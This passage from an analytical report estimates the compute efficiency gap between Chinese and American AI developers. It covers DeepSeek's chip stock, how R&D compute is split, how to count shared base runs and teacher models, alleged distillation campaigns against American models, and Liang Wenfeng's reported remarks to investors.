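This is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. For Kimi K3 and four other models, DePue couldn't rule out a specially configured AMD chip. The evidence about DeepSeek doesn't show how many chips there were, where they were or what hardware DeepSeek used for the rest of the training. DeepSeek could have rented the chips abroad, or they could have been in China. Large technology companies there increasingly buy B300s directly despite the controls, according to a Chinese report summarised by ETO.

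Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but trade data don't show which developers use them.

### How many chips DeepSeek has

Estimates of DeepSeek's chip stock differ, partly because they count different things. The last column of the table converts each estimate to H100 equivalents, based on peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

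| Date | Chips | Basis | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,000 A100s | High-Flyer's purchase before the controls | 3,100 |
| December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's report on V3, for that run only | 2,048 |
| January 2025 | about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation | SemiAnalysis, including High-Flyer's use | about 24,500 |
| May 2026 | about 20,000 "H-series" equivalents | leaked minutes | about 20,000 |

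Converting by peak speed halves the SemiAnalysis figure, because the Hopper generation includes the H20, which has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's access at around 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with H20s making up the remaining 30,000 or so. By this conversion, SemiAnalysis's estimate is about eight times the compute of High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s. ChinaTalk, introducing the 2024 interview, described it as "orders of magnitude" more.

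Most of the chips reported in the leaked minutes had arrived in the previous two months, so the estimates for 2025 and 2026 are less close than they look. DeepSeek would have had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents in March 2026, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for fourteen months earlier. Liang may have left out High-Flyer's chips or rented ones, or SemiAnalysis may have overestimated.

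Neither source is easy to check. SemiAnalysis relied on its own commercial model of chip supply. Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek's original R1 paper omitted the training compute because publishing it would have revealed a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 H800 hours for R1, which the 2,048 chips used for V3 could supply in three days. Unless that figure omits a great deal, R1's training compute is not evidence of a hidden stock.

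The minutes come from a transcript that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, which dates the meeting to 20 May. Fortune (2026) reports that Liang suspended a later funding round partly out of frustration over the online reports of his remarks. His reported frustration makes it more likely that at least some of the transcript is genuine. The chip count may still be inaccurate, because Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips and had reason to understate the existing stock.

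DeepSeek's published training runs are small enough to fit either estimate of its chip stock. V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, about 1% of what 24,500 H100 equivalents provide in a year. At V3's speed per chip, pre-training V4 Pro and V4 Flash would have taken 9.9 million H800 hours, which is about six weeks, or 11% of a year, on 10,000 chips.

A stock of 20,000 is also hard to reconcile with Liang's "twentieth". Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 87 times the 20,000. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers that Epoch AI covers, used 31 times as many. For 20,000 to be a twentieth, the rival would need 400,000, which is about what OpenAI had a year earlier. Liang may have been using old figures or referring to training compute.

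In another remark, reported in GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*, he did separate training from research. He estimated that training alone would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a model as large as the biggest American ones.

### How developers divide their R&D compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, data generation, basic research and unreleased models. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used these disclosures to make the same estimate for both companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

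| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share in final runs | Final-run spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax had 1/35 of OpenAI's compute measured by R&D spending, but 1/15 measured by final training runs, which would make its G 2.4 times as high. For Z.ai the two ratios are 1/23 and 1/18, which differ by only a factor of 1.3. The choice of rival matters about as much. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to reporting by The Information cited by Epoch AI. Relative to that figure, MiniMax's R&D ratio would be 1/29 and Z.ai's 1/19.

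The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies, but the final-run figures are estimates. Denain and Wu converted each model's training FLOP to chip-hours, assuming chips ran at 15–35% of peak speed in pre-training, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3. If MiniMax's chips ran at 35% of peak speed, as DeepSeek's did for V3, its final runs cost less, and their share of its spending total falls from 22.6% to about 15%.

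Much of MiniMax's high share of R&D spending on final runs comes from its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share is 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they couldn't also subtract MiniMax's spending on video research.

The share of Z.ai's compute spending that went to final runs may be overstated, because the disclosed total covers fees for outside computing services but not the cost of its own hardware. The total may also be too low for the period. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, reports that Z.ai spent 1.145 billion yuan (about $159 million) on computing power in the first half of 2025. That leaves only $57 million for the second half of 2024, which is little for a company that had an R&D budget of about $315 million that year and spends around 70% of its R&D budget on compute. If Z.ai spent half of its 2024 compute money in the second half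 of the year, the share in final runs drops to about 10%.

OpenAI's figure is also uncertain. It relies on financial documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $1 billion of research compute spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two years to arrive at $2 billion. Most of the final-run spending is for GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI estimated from cluster size, run length and hourly rent. That estimate ranges from $130 million, with all three inputs at their low ends, to $1.2 billion, with all three at their high ends.

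All these shares describe spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers fix errors. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be 17% of its R&D FLOP, and MiniMax's 22.6% would be 37%.

A developer that follows others should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question. The invented example, in which the constrained developer puts three times as large a share of its compute into final runs as the frontier developer does, may therefore not apply to every constrained developer.

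A developer's compute stock also includes the compute used to serve models to users, so final training runs take an even smaller share of the total. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, which means final training runs took about 7% of all its compute spending. In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving.

### What it takes to develop a new method

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. The published experiments behind them were mostly small, even though work other than final runs may use about nine tenths of R&D compute. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the original publication, including ablations, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

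The experiments behind the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 0.001% of V3's pre-training. Those for FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, took 6 × 10^20. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and don't require a full training run to test. Some of these nine innovations still need many chips to test. The experiments for ZeRO, which divides the data structures used to train a model among chips, used hardware with a combined speed of about 50 H100s.

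Barnett then found that about half of these innovations would have been possible under a compute limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow China's development of new methods, since its existing hardware is enough.

The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. Publications describe the experiments that worked and leave out the failures, which could account for much of an R&D budget. They often omit later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model, and the dataset contains nothing that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that developers with more compute have an advantage because testing how a method scales takes large runs. Barnett's two findings on growth also support this view. The FLOP used per innovation rose 2.5-fold a year, and if the trend continues, the median innovation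 of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Some research still seems to need little compute. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese news site's selection of quotations from the investor meeting, Liang says that research on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step, requires ideas and very few chips.

An estimate of G based on R&D compute, unlike one based on final runs, includes the compute used to find out which methods work at scale.

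### One base model behind several releases

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 once and built at least three later releases on it: R1, V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2-Exp in September. An analyst estimating each model's compute has to decide which models' totals should include that pre-training.

Epoch AI estimates V3's compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's reported chip-hours add about 0.2 × 10^24, and V3.2-Exp's total of about 3.8 × 10^24 implies that the two later steps added 0.4 × 10^24 between them. The table's equal split of that amount between V3.1 and V3.2-Exp is an assumption. The table gives each model's compute under three rules, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

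| Model | Whole base run charged to every model | Base run charged to V3 only | Base run divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| R1 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| V3.1 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| V3.2-Exp | 3.8 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Sum | 14.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Efficiency gain from V3 to V3.2-Exp | 17-fold | 320-fold | 15-fold |

The last row shows how each rule affects a trend line. V3.2-Exp scores 11.9 ECI points higher than V3, which is worth about 19 times as much compute at 28% per point. Counting the whole base run toward both models gives a 17-fold gain in nine months. Counting it only toward V3 raises the gain to 320-fold, because it treats V3.2-Exp as if DeepSeek had built it with almost no compute.

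Dividing the base run's compute equally among the models built on it gives a reasonable slope, but each model's share falls whenever another is released. V3's share was 3.4 when it came out, 1.7 after R1, 1.1 after V3.1 and 0.85 after V3.2-Exp, even though V3 itself had not changed.

G compares the compute needed to build each model from scratch, so each model's total should include the whole base run. Counting only R1's own 0.2 × 10^24 would lower its G against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 0.8 to 0.04. The base run should count only once toward a developer's total compute, or toward the share of it that goes into final runs, because DeepSeek ran it only once. Epoch AI follows both practices. Its database includes the base run in R1's compute, while its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending adds only 1–30% of the base model's compute for o1 and the other reasoning models.

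Mixing the two rules in one comparison can reverse the result. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP including its base model, ten times as much as R1. If an analyst counted all of R1's compute but only the extra 1–30% for o1, R1 would appear to have taken between a third of o1's compute and ten times as much.

Counting the full base run toward each model has drawbacks too. V3.2-Exp's base run used methods from late 2024. By September 2025, DeepSeek could perhaps have trained an equally good base model with less compute, in which case 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP overstates what it needed and G is too high. This rule also assigns all four models nearly the same compute, so a statistical fit attributes the whole rise in capability to better methods, even if unreported reinforcement learning explains part of it.

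Developers also share experiments across models. A DeepSeek team spent months developing multi-head latent attention for V2, and V3 and all its successors use it. Anyone estimating R&D compute per model has to allocate that work by one of these rules, and no published records show which experiments contributed to which model.

### Bounds instead of a point

An analyst can bound the size of a final training run without knowing how the developer divides its compute. The estimate 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens) gives a lower bound because it leaves out attention and post-training. The developer's installed chips give an upper bound, since a run can't use more than all of them for its whole duration.

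For V4 Pro, the 6ND formula gives at least 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The run used at most 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP if DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents before the spring of 2026, as the leaked minutes imply, and trained for no more than 90 days at V3's speed per chip. The upper bound would be higher if DeepSeek also used rented chips that Liang didn't count.

No reliable public estimates of training compute exist for the American frontier models of April 2026, so this section uses GPT-4.5 instead. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster size and training duration imply 86 to 396 million H100 hours, or 1.1 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP at V3's speed per chip.

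The lowest r combines the constrained developer's lower bound with the frontier developer's upper bound, and the highest r does the reverse. For V4 Pro and GPT-4.5, r is between 1/50 and 1/4. With CAISI's eight-month lag and the same 26-fold yearly rate as before, G is between 0.2 and 2.2, and uncertainty in the lag or the rate would widen that range. Using the ratio of installed chips, 1 to 87, would have given a single value of 0.1 for G, which is below the range.

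## Compute shared between developers: distillation, open weights and published methods

These bounds cover only operations on chips that DeepSeek controlled. A model can also benefit from compute that another developer used, which neither 6ND nor a count of DeepSeek's chips includes.

Distillation is the most disputed case. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the technical sense, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. In everyday use, a developer trains the student on text generated by the teacher. Rivals can use only a commercial model's text, because its owner doesn't reveal the full probabilities.

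Training on a rival model's answers hardly changes a model's recorded compute. Ten billion tokens of answers would add 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to a model of Kimi K2's size, less than 0.1% of its pre-training compute. The benefit appears as a higher score, unless the developer uses it to get the same score from a smaller model.

A developer that starts from another's open weights skips pre-training. DeepSeek did this when it distilled R1 into several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama families. Epoch AI calculates that the training data for this distillation came to about 4 billion tokens. One pass over the data takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's pre-training of that model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, if it used 18 trillion tokens as it did for the 72-billion-parameter version. Counting only DeepSeek's pass would understate the total compute by a factor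 of 4,500.

A stronger model can also grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and scaling01 thinks this can already count as distillation. The grader runs on its owner's chips, so the developer training the weaker model records less compute than if it had run its own grader.

Engineers also use other developers' models as coding assistants. Better code raises chip utilisation, which reduces chip-hours but leaves 6ND unchanged. scaling01 ranks Kimi K3, which anyone can download, level with Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip.

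Published methods save R&D compute because someone else has already run the failed experiments. These methods also reduce the training compute needed to reach a given score.

| What the developer borrows | Effect on its recorded training compute | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's outputs | almost none, or a fall if it trains a smaller model | rises |
| Open weights | falls by the whole pre-training run, if the analyst leaves that run out | rises above what its own compute could reach |
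| A grader | falls slightly, if it replaces a grader of its own | rises if the borrowed grader is more accurate |
| A coding assistant | none on 6ND, but chip-hours may fall | rises only indirectly |
| Published methods | falls for a given score | rises for a given amount of compute |

### What American developers and agencies allege

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American developers, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to a Reuters report in The News.

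Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Evidence linking it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading against rubrics, rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions | synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
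| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding and tool use | metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product roadmap |

In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The MiniMax evidence is the strongest, because Anthropic was observing the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The timing fits a developer that wanted to distill from the newest model, though an ordinary customer might switch to a better model just as fast.

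In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about a larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. CyberScoop reports that by September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers and put the peak of the Alibaba-linked traffic at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

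The US government has made similar accusations. In an April 2026 memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described industrial-scale distillation campaigns, mostly from China. He said the resulting models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On 8 September the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI said that six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 and had made distillation a core part of their strategy, as reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

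Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in making these accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also supports export controls. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, collects the allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic can also observe only requests, which, as the newsletter Latent Space points out, don't easily reveal whether a customer intends to train on the answers. The evidence that these companies used Claude heavily is therefore better than the evidence about what they did with its output.

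Most of the public replies come from the Chinese government. Its commerce ministry denied the September allegations and countered that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. DeepSeek, High-Flyer and Alibaba didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about the February and June accusations. Before the 2026 accusations, DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on R1. It acknowledged that the web text used to train V3 contained answers from OpenAI's models but denied adding them intentionally.

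### Is the volume large or small?

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, doubts that distillation explains much of Chinese developers' success. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table applies the same assumption to each developer and compares the result with the known number of tokens used to pre-train a model. The developers may have used the answers for other models.

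| Developer | Tokens from Claude | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5–3.8 billion | about 0.01% of V4 Pro's or less |
| Moonshot | 34–85 billion | 0.2–0.5% of Kimi K2's |
| MiniMax | 130–325 billion | – |
| Alibaba | 290–720 billion | 0.8–2% of Qwen3's |

The volume of these answers is better compared with fine-tuning data than with pre-training data, because developers use them mainly in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from examples. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. The amount Moonshot allegedly collected is two to four times that, and Lambert agrees that the combined volume for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

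He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible and suspects they were a small team's experiment. But their volume alone doesn't show that they were useless. By his own assumption, they contain 40% to 95% as many tokens as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen and Llama models, and those tokens had a large effect. However, the R1 tokens came from 800,000 examples on a well-chosen mix of problems, whereas some of the exchanges with Claude concerned grading and censorship.

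The length of an exchange is the least reliable number in all these estimates. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, every figure in the table would be at least ten times too high. The agencies' "billions of tokens" for six companies would be consistent with shorter exchanges, but the phrase is too vague to establish their length.

Lambert's better argument is that distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance. In reinforcement learning, the model has to learn from its own attempts rather than a rival's answers, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process. He thinks it helps most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics,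 where American models are far ahead. He also reports that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that the builders of open training recipes have struggled to switch to stronger teachers.

Release dates support part of Lambert's case. He argues that Fable 5, launched on 9 June, came too late to be used in training GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 came out only 19 days before GLM-5.2, so it can't have shaped much of that model. Later models may be different, since one distillation case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

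A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the capability gap has narrowed. In the same article, published by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Benchmark trends are not enough to show which account is right. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart, the American lead grew from about 3 ECI points in January 2025 to about 9 that November, even though the agencies say the distillation began in late 2024. But the lead might have grown even more without it.

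scaling01 looked for a date when Chinese developers began improving unusually fast on the Artificial Analysis index and found one between August and October 2025. He doesn't trust this as a sign of distillation, because developers can tune their models to that index and he had picked the two fastest-growing Chinese developers.

### Experiments on distilled models

DeepSeek's R1 paper contains the most useful public experiment. The company trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on R1's answers, and another with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. It also distilled R1 into a smaller Qwen model. The scores are percentages on two mathematics tests and one science test.

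| Model | Training after the base model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | R1's answers | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | R1's answers | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

On all three tests, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model beats the larger model trained by reinforcement learning. If Alibaba trained both base models on the same number of tokens, the smaller one took less than half the pre-training compute, so access to R1's answers made up for at least a 2.3-fold difference in pre-training compute on these tests, and more if we also count the reinforcement learning.

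This is a lower bound for three narrow tests. Longer or better reinforcement learning might have closed some of the gap, and Chinese developers now do far more of it than DeepSeek did in this experiment. The distilled models were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning, which would probably have raised their scores.

Epoch AI compared distillation with extra pre-training as ways to improve Qwen models. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score. The average reduction over many skills would probably be smaller than the reduction for MATH. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of their training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six.

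People preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model may have several times fewer parameters. This hints that small models can keep much of a larger model's broader ability. Small distilled models do worse at recalling facts, however. In an Epoch AI analysis, the author warns that developers can tune them too closely to particular benchmarks, and tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

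A saving of that size would equal the efficiency gap Liang described in 2024. A constrained developer could have closed a fourfold gap through better engineering, by training on a rival model's outputs, or both, and the 6ND estimate of its training compute would be the same in every case.

### How to charge for a teacher

When estimating the compute behind a student model, an analyst can leave out the teacher, include the compute used to write the teacher's answers, or also include a share of the teacher's training. With R1 as the teacher and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, the student's own training comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it Alibaba's pre-training. Writing 4 billion tokens of answers took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too little to change the total at this precision. Adding all of R1's training, 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly doubles the total.

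A thought experiment shows what each rule implies. Two firms train identical students, each with 50 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Of those tokens, 100 billion are answers from the same teacher, which has 200 billion active parameters and took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Firm A owns the teacher, and Firm B pays to use it. (All these values are invented.)

| Rule | Charge for each student (10^24 FLOP) |
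|---|---|
| Nothing for the teacher | 3.00 |
| The answers | 3.04 |
| The answers and a tenth of the teacher's training | 5.44 |
| The answers and all of the teacher's training | 27.04 |

Any rule for counting the teacher's compute gives the two students the same total, as it should, provided the analyst applies it to both. But if an analyst counts only what ran on each firm's own chips, Firm A's total includes the teacher and Firm B's doesn't, so B looks nine times as efficient with an identical model. Comparisons of R&D compute use this method. An American developer's total includes the compute for the large models that taught its small ones, while a Chinese developer's total leaves out the compute for any American model that taught its own.

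American developers use teacher models too. Lambert says they keep some models internal just to generate training data, and scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, counting an American teacher's compute toward Kimi K3 but not counting Mythos Preview's toward Fable 5 would be as one-sided as doing the reverse.

A student's compute total should include the teacher's training only if the teacher would not have existed otherwise, regardless of who owns it. If Firm A built the teacher to serve customers, neither student caused its training, so each total should include only the compute used to generate the answers. If a developer trains a model purely to teach another, as DeepSeek did with V4's specialist models, the student's total should include all the compute used to train and run the teacher.

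There is no natural way to choose what share of the teacher's training compute to count toward a student. Dividing it by the number of students has the same flaw as dividing a base run among its releases. Dividing it by tokens usually makes the share tiny. If the teacher writes 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime and 100 billion of them are for one student, that student's share is 0.1% of the training compute, which is less than the compute used to write those 100 billion tokens.

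Even the compute used to generate the answers can be hard to assign. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly. A developer that trains five models on the same answers has to divide that compute among them, as it would divide the compute used to train a shared base model.

G depends on the choice of rule. Suppose a frontier developer with no teacher would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match the two students. If the compute for the answers is counted toward Firm B's total, G is 0.25 relative to that developer and 1 relative to Firm A's student. Counting all of the teacher's training toward Firm B's total gives a G of 2.3 relative to the developer with no teacher.

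The comparison with Firm A's student is the fairest measure of the efficiency gap, because both firms have a teacher and both totals include the compute used to generate its answers. It doesn't measure how Firm B would fare if A withdrew access to its teacher. B would then need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times as much as with the teacher, assuming its methods are as good as the frontier's. Counting all of the teacher's training compute in B's total would give more than twice that figure, because training a student directly takes less compute than first building a much larger model to teach it.

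Interconnected, a newsletter, predicts that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback. It also predicts that independent start-ups would suffer more than large technology groups, which have their own data. If American developers block distillation, comparing the capability lags of Moonshot, a start-up, and Alibaba, a large group, will test the second prediction, though the new chip controls will also affect those lags over the same months.

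The three agencies object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 omits the true cost of distilled data. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens of answers would cost $40,000, less than 1% of the published figure, and 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million. The omission is large only if the agencies also count part of the cost of developing the teacher model. A commercial price already covers some of that cost, because AI companies set prices partly to recover their training spending.

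Developers that buy another model's answers also benefit from computing power that chip controls would otherwise deny them. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, and he thinks accessing a banned model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic argues instead that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips, which would make it another reason for export controls. However, the fine-tuning step needs few chips. Training a model of Kimi K2's size on 400 billion tokens takes 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 30 hours on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3. Anthropic's argument is stronger for the reinforcement learning that follows fine-tuning.

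### American use of Chinese models and methods

Sharing between developers narrows the efficiency gap only if it helps the constrained developers more than it helps others. Distillation probably does, because the stronger models are American. Open weights and published methods are available to everyone.

The investment firm Sequoia Capital reports that Western companies build applications on Chinese open models and that Western AI developers use them as teachers. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The terms of service for GPT and Claude forbid this, so a Chinese open model can be the best teacher an American start-up may lawfully use.

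If Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had itself been trained on Claude's outputs, Inkling would have benefited indirectly from some of Anthropic's compute. An analyst who adds the teacher model's training compute to every student model's total would then have to count both K2.5's and Claude's training compute toward Inkling. The same Claude training run would appear in three developers' totals.

Outsiders sometimes look for such borrowing by comparing which words and phrases each model overuses, then inferring which models learned from which. One reading of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. An Epoch AI article describes the method but expresses uncertainty about how much weight to give it. The article also mentions suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

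Methods spread more easily than models, sometimes before publication. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its debut and before its details were public. The team's program scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that the team used roughly half as much compute.

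Copying still takes time, because a developer that learned a rival's method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. In those three months, frontier developers would gain the equivalent of 2.3 times as much compute, at the 26-fold yearly rate from Ho and colleagues' fit. Developers also still have to run most of their own experiments when methods are published, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on R&D than on final runs.

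Because frontier developers can copy published methods too, a constrained developer's innovation may not narrow the gap for long. Suppose a constrained developer needs 400 units of compute where a frontier developer needs 100, so that G is 4. The constrained developer finds a method that halves its requirement to 200, and G falls to 2. It then publishes the method. If the method is new to the frontier developer, the frontier developer adopts it and needs only 50 units. G returns to 4, even though the constrained developer is twice as efficient as before.

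If the frontier developer already had an equivalent method, it gains nothing from the publication and G stays at 2. If the frontier developer finds its own method that halves its requirement and keeps it secret, G doubles. Because the leading American developers publish little, their discoveries tend to stay secret for longer than those of Chinese developers.

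## Has the fourfold gap narrowed?

The usual argument that Chinese developers have become more efficient relative to the frontier has three premises:

1. Chinese models trail American ones by no more months than before.
2. Chinese developers have less compute, relative to American ones, than before.
3. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by its developer's efficiency.

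If all three are true, it seems to follow that Chinese developers have become relatively more efficient and that the efficiency gap G has fallen below the factor of four Liang estimated in 2024. Liang's remarks to investors in May 2026 are the best-known source of numbers for this argument.

### What Liang told investors in 2026

A text of the four-hour meeting began circulating online in late July. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Bloomberg hasn't verified it. The Chinese text looks like an uncorrected automatic transcript. Product names are garbled and some sentences break off, so individual numbers could be wrong too.

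Yicai Global summarises Liang's main claim as a lag of about 12 to 18 months behind leading American companies, with around a twentieth of their computing power. In the Chinese transcript, he puts the lag at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and two years within a few sentences, then settles on one to two years. He calls this a "narrative" that he wants to rewrite, and his figures sound more like rough estimates than measurements.

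Liang doesn't say which compute he means, only that "we" did it with a twentieth of America's compute. He was answering a question about China's shortage of computing hardware, so "we" may mean Chinese developers in general. Soon afterwards he mentions an order-of-magnitude gap in overall compute, which suggests he meant chip stocks. But DeepSeek's roughly 20,000 chips were far less than a twentieth of OpenAI's.

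Another of his remarks applies better to training runs. He estimated that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, according to Yicai. V4 Pro has 49 billion, about a sixteenth as many. If a model of that larger size also trained on a quarter more tokens, then by the 6ND formula V4 Pro used about a twentieth as much training compute. The 800 billion is also a guess, because American developers don't publish these parameter counts.

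DeepSeek's share of compute may be about to rise. Liang told investors that he would buy every chip he could get at a reasonable price, and that spending 20 billion yuan on chips in 2026 would be a superb result. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which also quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". He estimated that four of the Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip, so the allocation is equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. He thought that was enough to train a current-generation model but not a next-generation one. At best, he expected DeepSeek to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026.

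### Months behind

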